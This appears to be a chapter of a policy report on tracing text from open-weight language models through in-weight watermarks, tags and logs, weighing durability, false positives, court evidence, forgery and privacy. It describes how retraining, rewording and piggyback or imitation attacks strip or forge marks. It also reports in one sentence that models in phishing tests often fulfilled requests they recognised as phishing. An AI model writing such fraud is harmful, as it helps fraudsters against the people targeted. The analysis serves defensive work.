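**OpenMark**, the method that Xue and colleagues propose, addresses the copy's trouble in learning an arbitrary rule. It trains the language model together with a small network that chooses which tokens to favour based on the preceding ten words. Because the two adjust to each other, the network arrives at a rule that the model can learn. The developer keeps the network as the detector. Part of the training stops the network from favouring no tokens, which would be the easiest rule to learn. OpenMark also uses a technique from work on tamper-resistant refusals. During training, it estimates which small change to the weights would do most to erase the mark, then adjusts the weights so that such a change erases less of it.

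On unaltered Llama 3 8B, OpenMark's detection rate was 92% at a 1% false positive rate. Its text had a perplexity of 4.2, compared with 3.6 for the unmarked model and 4.9 for the distilled green list. Perplexity measures how poorly another model predicts the text, so lower is better.

**OpenStamp** changes only the last layer, a table of weights that turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. Bakshi and colleagues add an offset to this table that does the work of the green-list software. One part of the offset recognises what kind of passage the model is writing, another chooses among 254 ready-made green lists, and a third adds the bonus. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, which is meant to help the mark survive rewording. The detector asks how much more likely each token is under the marked model than under the original, and averages over the text:

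score = (1/T) × Σ log(p_marked / p_original)

At 1% false positives, this method found over 99% of marked texts. However, a given score threshold has no fixed false-positive rate, because the score's usual value on unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. A threshold that gives 1% false positives on news articles may give a different rate on office email. Counting green tokens or computing ψ avoids that problem.

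Bakshi and colleagues replaced the one altered layer with a blank one and trained it on 800 million tokens. The model could still hardly write, with a perplexity of 352 against 15 for the marked version.

All these methods require the developer to keep a key, the original weights or the detector network secret. Outsiders who want to check an email have to ask the developer or use a checking service the developer runs. OpenStamp and GaussMark also have to run every text they check through the language model, which is practical for one fraud case but expensive for all of a mail provider's traffic.

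### What further training does to a mark

People who download open models often change them, mostly for innocent reasons. Gloaguen and colleagues count almost 200,000 edited models on Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads, so they tested whether watermarks survive ordinary changes, a property they call durability. They watermarked Llama 2 7B in several ways, altered the weights in ways users commonly do, and had each version write 200-token continuations of 100 news texts.

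Compression did little harm to the distilled green-list watermark. When the weights were stored at lower precision, as home users often do to fit a model on their machine, the detection rate stayed at 98% or 99% with a 5% false positive rate. Deleting the least important half of the weights made no real difference either.

Merging reduced detection more. Hobbyists often blend the weights of two models to combine their strengths. When the marked model was blended evenly with its unmarked original, detection fell to 50% for the distilled mark and 68% for GaussMark. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that this test is harsher than normal practice, where the blended models usually all descend from the same marked release.

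Further training on web text weakened the distilled mark most. The detection rate fell from 99% to 35% after 500 steps and to 22% after 2,500. A detector guessing at random would score 5%. With 100 texts per test, the 35% could easily be 26% or 45%, but the rate clearly fell. The training was not meant to remove the mark. It weakened the mark because the new text was unmarked and the model learned to imitate it.

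Those 500 steps used about 8 million tokens, which should take about half an hour and cost a few dollars at the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' biology retraining. Their filtered models withstood retraining for far longer. A watermark is probably easier to remove because it is a pattern of word choice that training on almost any unmarked text works against, whereas almost no ordinary text teaches dangerous biology.

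The table gives detection rates at 5% false positives, on general text rather than on the subject of the new training.

| Mark and tester | Further training | Before | After a short run | After a longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list, Gloaguen and colleagues | Web text, 500 and 2,500 steps | 99% | 35% | 22% |
| GaussMark, Gloaguen and colleagues | Web text, 500 and 2,500 steps | 99% | 48% | 29% |
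| Distilled green list, Gloaguen and colleagues | Maths, 500 and 2,500 steps | 99% | 75% | 55% |
| GaussMark, Gloaguen and colleagues | Maths, 500 and 2,500 steps | 99% | 69% | 66% |
| Distilled green list, Xue and colleagues | Maths, 300 and 1,500 steps | 96% | 48% | 23% |
| OpenMark, Xue and colleagues | Maths, 300 and 1,500 steps | 99% | 70% | 37% |

Xue and colleagues' distilled green list faded much faster than Gloaguen's under the same kind of training, probably because the teams used different base models and settings. Comparisons within one team's tests are therefore safer than comparisons between teams. In Xue's tests, OpenMark clearly beat the older methods but still lost most of its strength in 1,500 steps. At the stricter setting of 1% false positives, it detected 43% of texts after 300 steps and 17% after 1,500.

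LoRA, a gentler kind of retraining, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. It is very popular because it takes little computing power. In Gloaguen's tests, the distilled watermark was still detected 76% of the time after 500 LoRA steps on web text, and 99% of the time after LoRA training on maths. Many hobbyists' adaptations would probably keep their watermarks by accident.

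### Marks that do not reach new tasks

The table's maths rows look better than its web-text rows partly because the detector was checking writing on other subjects, and a model trained on maths problems still writes about the news much as it did before. When Gloaguen and colleagues instead checked the models' answers to maths questions, none of the marks held up. A mark fades fastest in the kind of writing the new training covers, which is usually the kind the person wanted the model for.

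Someone who trains a model on business correspondence to make its emails more convincing would therefore weaken the watermark most in emails, without intending to and perhaps without knowing it existed. The altered model could still do well on a watermark check that uses general text.

OpenStamp's results follow the same pattern. Bakshi and colleagues trained marked models to follow instructions, a step that turns a raw model into an assistant. The detection rate at 1% false positives stayed at 100% on news text. On answers to instructions, it was 70% for Llama 2 7B and 45% for Mistral 7B, compared with 9% and 22% for the distilled green list. A request for a phishing email is an instruction, so the lower figures are more relevant to fraud. An older method called Unremovable did at least as well as OpenStamp on those answers, but it adds a component that popular models lack, so people can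 easily find and remove that component.

Bakshi and colleagues also trained their marked models on web text for 2,500 steps, about 60 million tokens, to simulate an attempt to remove the mark. All four marks they compared kept weakening, although OpenStamp's stayed the easiest to detect. They used LoRA, so full retraining would probably have weakened the marks more. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on MarkTune for 1,500 steps. Its mark faded no faster than GaussMark's and stayed stronger mostly because it had started stronger.

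Distilling the mark for longer helps it survive further training somewhat better. Gloaguen and colleagues tried this on an already trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of further training on maths, the detection rate at 5% false positives was 91%, against 66% for the usual amount. After training on web text the gain was smaller, 84% against 73%. A GPT-2 that learned the mark from the start of its training did better after maths (96%) but worse after web text (79%). Using more than 9 billion tokens is unlikely to help much, because the gains soon levelled off. Either method would be expensive for a large model, and nobody knows whether the gain would carry over.

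### Rewording

Editing the text can make a watermark harder to detect, even if the mark in the weights is perfect. Suppose someone rewrites half of the 200-token email that had 80 green tokens. The untouched half keeps about 40 green tokens, the new half has about 25 by chance, and z drops from 4.9 to about 2.4. The real z would be lower, because changing a word also changes the green list for the next word.

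OpenStamp was built with rewording in mind. When another model reworded the marked texts, OpenStamp's detection rate at 1% false positives was 91% for Llama 2 7B and 79% for Mistral 7B, compared with about 60% for the distilled green list on both. MarkTune's detection rate was 84% after light rewording but only 27% after heavy rewording. OpenMark's was 32% after one pass by a recent model and 17% after three. The rewording tools differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that detection depends as much on how thoroughly someone rewords a text as on the choice of watermark.

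Few fraudsters will reword emails to remove watermarks if nobody checks for them, but many more would if mail providers began blocking watermarked messages.

### Tags that appear only in harmful text

A conditional tag can be detected without a statistical test, because the detector only has to look for one particular mark. Paladin (Pang et al., NDSS 2026) is a tag of this kind for phishing emails. The cue that triggers the tag and the tag itself can each be explicit or implicit, and Pang and colleagues report detection accuracy above 90% for all four resulting designs.

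A tag such as a zero-width space can appear in text of any length, and a mail provider can look for it without a copy of the model. This makes it far easier to use than OpenStamp or GaussMark.

In phishing tests by Mishra and colleagues, models often recognised a phishing request and fulfilled it anyway. Tags also make use of this, because a model that can tell what it is writing can label it, even if it won't refuse. But a request that looks like ordinary office work gives the model no reason to add a label.

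Accuracy above 90% on unaltered text and weights is weak evidence that tracing would work against someone trying to avoid detection. A tag is a small part of the text, and anyone can edit the text. The behaviour that produces the tag is in the weights, so further training can weaken it, as it can weaken refusals and watermarks. A mail filter that looks for tags could still catch careless fraudsters at almost no cost, but it could not treat an untagged email as safe.

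### Metadata and logs

Metadata and generation logs do not depend on word choice, so none of the durability results apply to them.

Metadata is stored in the file alongside the content. It can record exactly which service made the content and when, without a detection threshold or minimum length. It suits images and documents shared as files much better than text copied into an email.

A generation log stays with whoever ran the model. Retraining the model does not change what is already in the log, and a 30-token text message is as easy to look up as a long report. Since the log contains the whole text, an investigator can also search it for passages that resemble a reworded email, although the matches become less certain the more the email has been reworded. This works only if the deployer keeps a log and the investigator knows whom to ask.

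| Method | Closed service | Open model on a hosting platform | Unaltered weights on a private machine | Retrained weights on a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Works until someone copies the text out | Same, if the platform adds it | Only if the user's software adds it | Same |
| Watermark added by the software | Works | Works if the platform switches it on | Only if the user switches it on | Same; retraining does not weaken it |
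| In-weight watermark | Works | Works | Works | Weakens, often to below half |
| Conditional tag | Works for one kind of harmful text | Same | Same | Probably weakens |
| Generation log | Works | Works if the platform keeps one | Only if the user keeps one | Same |

Only in-weight watermarks and conditional tags can help trace content from uncooperative users, and they are most reliable when the user does not modify the model. Many users won't, including people who misuse a model on impulse. Logs are a better way to trace text from commercial services.

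### What "opt-in" does to coverage

A high detection rate helps investigators only if the text in front of them came from a marked model. Roughly,

share of fraudulent texts traced = a × d

where a is the share that marked models wrote and d is the detection rate on those texts, after whatever has happened to the weights and the words.

Suppose that the developers of half the open models fraudsters use chose to add a mark, and that the detector finds 90% of marked texts. Investigators could then trace 45% of the fraudulent texts. If half of the fraudsters on marked models switch to unmarked ones, the share drops to 22.5%. If the others also retrain their models so that the detector finds only 35% of their texts, it drops to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show how tracing can work much less well in practice than in the laboratory.

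Developers decide whether to put a watermark in a model's weights, but a fraudster could easily switch to another developer's model, and he needs only one good model without a watermark. He could also easily identify the marked models if developers announced their watermarks, which a disclosure duty might require.

Requiring the mark would raise *a* over time, but only through new releases. OpenStamp does not suit models whose original weights are already public, as Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge. They have released marked versions of four popular models, but anyone who wants an unmarked copy can download the original. The method probably doesn't suit a volunteer who adapts Qwen either, since Alibaba's version is already public.

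Developers also have reasons not to watermark their models voluntarily. Watermarking reduces the quality of ordinary writing only slightly, and OpenMark's largest loss on four standard tests of reasoning and knowledge was 0.43 percentage points. But when Xue and colleagues watermarked an agent that searches for information in several steps before it answers, its accuracy dropped by 8.4%. A developer whose rivals do not watermark their models might not accept such a loss without something in return, such as protection from liability.

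A voluntary mark would still pass from a marked release to the services built on it, to users who never change the weights, and to many hobbyists' LoRA adaptations. Zhao and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate a marked one picked up most of the mark. Nearly all the text traced this way would come from people no investigator is looking for.

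## What a trace proves, and what it costs in privacy

Suppose a detector finds a mark in a phishing email even though the fraudster altered both the model and the wording. An investigator must still work out whom the mark leads to and convince a court that it is neither a mistake nor a forgery. Traces that lead to a particular person are better evidence, but they also reveal more about everyone else who uses the model.

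### What each kind of trace points to

A watermark shared by every copy of a model identifies only the model, though *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes one that also identifies the version. Either identification can be wrong, because a model trained on watermarked text can learn to reproduce the watermark.

A developer could instead put a different key in each copy, so that a mark would point to whoever downloaded that copy. GaussMark seems suited to this, because each copy would need only a fresh list of random numbers. But the developer or hosting platform would have to identify every downloader. Each copy would also have its own hash, making it harder to match a published disclosure to the file. And if a student reposts a copy, every email that strangers write with it will be marked with the student's key.

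The chance of a false match grows with each extra key, a problem that Fu and Russell (2025) analyse in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*. A developer that gave each of 3 million downloads its own key and wanted to keep the overall false-match rate at 1% could allow each key a rate of only about 1 in 300 million. That requires a z threshold of about 5.8, so the 200-token email with 80 green tokens, which scored 4.9, would no longer count as marked. Fu and Russell propose putting two marks in the same text, one to show that it is marked and one to identify the user.

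Several users could also combine their watermarked texts to make the result harder to trace. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a detector can still trace the combined text to one of them if the text contains enough watermarked material. That person may not be the one who organised the fraud.

A generation log identifies an account, which may belong to an office where ten people share a password, to someone whose password a criminal has stolen, or to an app company with thousands of customers of its own. In these cases, the log doesn't identify an author. Even if the account holder was at the keyboard, they may have pasted in somebody else's email and asked the model to fix the spelling.

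### One detector, two uses

In a hypothetical example, suppose a detector finds 90% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. An investigator runs it on 10,000 emails that people have reported as phishing, 1,000 of which carry the mark. A mail provider runs the same detector on a million ordinary emails, 1,000 of which also carry the mark.

| | Known phishing emails | Ordinary emails |
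|---|---|---|
| Emails checked | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Emails with the mark | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged rightly | 900 | 900 |
| Flagged wrongly | 90 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 91% | 8% |

In general, the share of flags that are correct is

m × d / (m × d + (1 − m) × f)

where m is the share of texts that carry the mark, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The detector is equally good in both cases. Only m has changed, from one email in ten to one in a thousand.

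A correct flag is also weaker evidence of fraud in ordinary mail, because it shows only that a marked model wrote the email, and most people who use that model to write emails are not committing fraud. If the provider blocked everything the detector flagged, it would block thousands of wrongly flagged, unmarked emails along with the harmless marked ones.

The provider could raise the threshold until the detector wrongly flags only one unmarked email in 100,000. It would still find roughly two-thirds of marked 200-token emails in which 40% of the tokens are green. In a million emails, that makes about 650 correct flags and 10 wrong ones. But at that threshold the detector would find only about 3% of marked 50-token emails, and rewording or retraining would lower both detection rates. Screening can therefore work on long, unaltered text, but a careful fraudster won't send such text.

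Something similar has happened with images. In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector, which looks for Google's invisible watermark, to the public. The British fact-checker Full Fact found five politicians' photographs that the tool classified as made or edited with Google's AI, although the people who posted them said they had not used AI. Full Fact could not rule out small accidental edits, and it did not measure how often such errors occur. Google told Full Fact that checking images without prior suspicion raises the chance of a false positive. Google then changed the tool, which now returns "Unsure" for all five. A few days later the tool flagged another MP's photograph.

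The detector handles about a million requests a day, according to reports cited in International Business Times' *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide*. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 unmarked files, it could produce up to 100 false flags a day.

Tracing therefore suits cases where investigators start with a suspicious text and have other evidence to consider alongside the mark. It is poorly suited to screening, unless a flag leads only to further review.

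### Error rates in court

US federal judges use the five Daubert criteria to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. These include whether a method has a known error rate and whether experts generally accept it. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) tested three text watermarks, including the green-list method and an open-source version of SynthID for text, and none met more than two of the five criteria.

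For each method, the detectors recognised only 5 to 9 of the 30 marked texts, even before anyone had altered them. After another model reworded the texts, nearly all the detectable ones lost their marks. Tamim and Khan imagine a defence lawyer rewording the prosecution's text in front of the judge until the mark disappears.

That demonstration would be less damaging than it sounds, because a mark that is present still needs some explanation even if rewording could have removed it. It does show that a missing mark proves little. The low detection rates come from small samples and, for two of the methods, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Detection by those two methods also required a z-score of at least 4.0, which only about one unmarked text in 30,000 would reach by chance.

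False positives matter more in a trial. The two green-list detectors in the study flagged none of 237 reworded human texts, which on its own shows only that their true false-positive rate is probably below 1.6%. The SynthID version flagged 10 of 184, or 5.4%. A court would want to know the rate for texts like the one in the case. A prosecutor should not present a 1% false-positive rate as 99% certainty of guilt, because most flags can still be wrong at that rate, as they were in the ordinary mail above.

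Tamim and Khan compare watermarks with bite-mark and hair evidence. American courts accepted both kinds of evidence for decades, and some of the people convicted were innocent. In 2009, a national review found that nobody had properly validated either one.

### Who holds the key

The developer normally holds the detection key, so police have to ask the developer whether its own model wrote the email, and the developer might prefer not to find out. If it does report a match, the accused person's expert can't check the result without the key. Tamim and Khan would reject any method whose error rates outsiders can't compute for themselves.

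A judge could order the developer to reveal the key to both sides. A closed service could then switch to a new key for future text, but an open-weight developer with a mark in the weights couldn't change the key for copies people have already downloaded. If the key leaked from one trial, its mark would be much less reliable in later ones. It would be safer to let a court-appointed expert run the detector in confidence, or to give the key to a public body that serves both investigators and defendants.

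A public detector would let anyone check a result, but *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) shows that attackers can also use it to evade detection or forge the mark. Without the key, a fraudster can reword his email and recheck it until the flag disappears, and someone who wants to frame a company can keep editing a text until the flag appears. Using several keys makes a mark harder to steal, but the same paper finds that it also makes the mark easier to remove.

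Google's detector requires users to log in, so Google could limit repeated checks. It accepts images, video and audio but not text, so for now the public can't use it to check an email.

### Forged marks

The easiest forgery alters a genuine text. For example, a fraudster could get a copy of a staff notice that a company's personnel department wrote with an AI assistant that watermarks its text, replace one link with one that steals passwords, and send it on. The detector will still find the watermark because the assistant wrote nearly every word, even though it did not write the malicious link.

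*No Free Lunch* shows that making a mark more robust makes it easier to alter marked text without removing the mark, which the paper calls a piggyback attack. A mark that survives an honest user's edits also survives a fraudster's. One changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so no detector can safely treat small edits as harmless.

A forger can also train another model to imitate a watermark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment with a watermarked Llama 2 chat model that refused every harmful request in the test. A different model, trained on samples of its output, answered 71% of the harmful requests. Those answers typically scored so high for the watermark that only about one unmarked text in 500 would match them. A court relying on the watermark would have blamed the model that refused. The answers were long, with a median of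 593 tokens, which made the watermark easier to detect.

*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents statistical tests that look for signs these forgeries leave in the text. The tests reliably separated imitated marks from genuine ones for all the learning-based methods tried. They would probably not help with the altered notice, because most of its words came from the marked model.

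Forgery matters less when a mark identifies only a model, since anyone can download an open model and produce genuinely marked text with it. If each copy has its own key, a forger who obtains someone's copy can frame that person.

### What a tamper-evident log records

A log entry can also be false, because whoever keeps the log can edit it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log that reveals such edits. Each entry records the time, the type of event, who or what caused it, and which model, dataset and deployment it concerns. It also contains a hash, computed from the entry and the hash before it:

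h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

H is the hash function, and a tiny change in the data gives a completely different hash. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and neither does the link from entry 41. An auditor finds the break by recomputing the chain from the start. A dishonest company could hide the change by recomputing that hash and every later one, so the log needs an outside check. Ojewale and colleagues suggest cryptographic signatures, outside timestamping services, or a neutral body that keeps the record.

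The proposal covers the whole life of a system, including who approved each release and any exceptions they granted. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank could look up which version was running, what instructions it had, and who had authorized it. The bank would still have to work out why the customer got bad advice, because the log records the order of events but not their causes.

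The proposal is less suited to phishing investigations, where investigators need to find out which customer received a particular text. To protect privacy, it recommends logging hashes and redacted summaries, with stricter access controls on any fuller records. Investigators who have the model's exact output can compute its hash and look for a match. If the fraudster has changed the greeting or added a link, the hash will no longer match, and only a log of the full text would help. Investigators will therefore often fail to find the fraudster when the logs reveal little about customers.

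Ojewale and colleagues have built a small working version, but leave the question of how auditors would use one to later research. They also don't settle who should control access or how long to keep the data, but they insist that the log record each inspection of its contents.

Police and courts can order a company to hand over any such log it has. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in 62 of them, covering 84 accounts, according to Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts*. Regulators and auditors would have less reason to demand one. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, which would not normally include an office writing assistant. China's six-month rule covers only output that a user asked to have without a visible label. The independent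 auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would see a company's confidential records, but they would use them to judge its safety practices, not to find the sender of one email.

### Logs and marks in real cases

Courts already see chatbot records. A Washington Post review, which Digital Trends summarises, found that parties had cited chatbot conversations in 12 civil and criminal cases over two years. *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026) describes several criminal cases. In the Palisades Fire case in Los Angeles, prosecutors cite the accused man's question to ChatGPT about whether a person is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire, and they say he was inventing an innocent explanation. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says ChatGPT logs are "neither a confession nor a crime scene" and wants the court to exclude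 some of the records.

In these cases, investigators used the records as evidence of what a particular suspect was thinking. A phishing investigation starts with a text and no suspect, so the company would have to search every customer's conversations for that text. This is a much broader intrusion, and a judge who would readily approve a search of one suspect's records might refuse it.

Some records come from the user's own device rather than the company. In a Missouri case about 17 damaged cars, the suspect let police search his phone, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT whether investigators could tell he was responsible. If a program that runs a model on a laptop saves its conversations, police with the laptop could find them the same way, but they would first need to identify the owner.

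No published case seems to show police or a court relying on a text watermark. The closest example concerns an image. In July 2026 the fact-checkers at Snopes used Google's watermark to show that a picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed was AI-generated, as The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports. The watermark had survived screenshots across several platforms, but it did not identify who had made the picture.

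One reason for the lack of cases may be that text marks are new. OpenAI announced that it would watermark ChatGPT's answers, but only for users in the EU, according to UNIAN's *Google випустила новий інструмент для виявлення ШІ-контенту*.

### Anonymity, confidentiality and compelled disclosure

A watermark shared by every copy of a model does little harm to honest users' privacy. It might reveal that an employee used a certain model to polish an anonymous complaint about her employer, but that would help identify her only if few people there used that model. A separate key for each download could identify her directly, and so could a log if the employer obtained it in a lawsuit. The danger is greater when a government wants to know who wrote a leaflet.

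Many people run models locally to avoid leaving such records. Sokhansanj cites researchers who use local models to remove patients' names from radiology reports. Lawyers worry that a cloud service's logs could expose a client's secrets or void legal privilege, the rule that keeps communications between lawyer and client out of court. Activists can draft material on a local model without letting a company or state record every prompt.

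The lawyers' concern has some basis. In February 2026 a US federal judge ruled that an executive could not use legal privilege to keep his conversations with Claude from prosecutors. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the executive's lawyers had not told him to use it. Deleting a conversation may not protect it either, because OpenAI says it can keep data longer when the law requires.

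OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is "very afraid" that governments will use chat logs for surveillance, and wants the law to protect those logs. Nils Gilman, a historian at the Berggruen Institute, told Levenson that people who consult a chatbot as they would a doctor or lawyer should get similar protection. He argues that lawmakers made conversations with doctors and lawyers privileged because society gains more from honest conversations than it loses in evidence. The same reasoning counts against a general duty to log chats. People who expect someone to read their questions will ask fewer of them, including questions about their health or legal rights.

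A law could protect privacy and still allow some searches of a log. It could require a court order for every search, limit searches to serious crimes, and make companies delete old entries. These limits would protect people from casual requests, but not from a government that ignores its own courts.

### Whether opt-in settles it

Supporters of optional tracing reply that nobody has to give up this privacy. A doctor or an activist can leave tracing off, while a newspaper that wants to prove where its text came from can turn it on. Sokhansanj proposes this kind of arrangement for local models, with safety layers that users can configure or disable. Researchers working on dangerous subjects, for example, could choose to keep an audit log.

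Making marking optional protects privacy only if the user makes the choice, not if a developer builds the mark into the weights or a hosted service decides what to log. Even users who can choose may come under pressure to mark their text. If most businesses did so, people might begin to treat unmarked text as suspicious, which would most hurt those with good reasons for anonymity.

The objection to voluntary schemes is that people who misuse models won't opt in. Google DeepMind (2024) partly concedes this about SynthID, which it says "isn’t built to directly stop motivated adversaries" such as hackers, though it can make misuse harder. Sokhansanj also acknowledges that voluntary schemes depend on companies' willingness to take part, and that commercial pressure often outweighs it.
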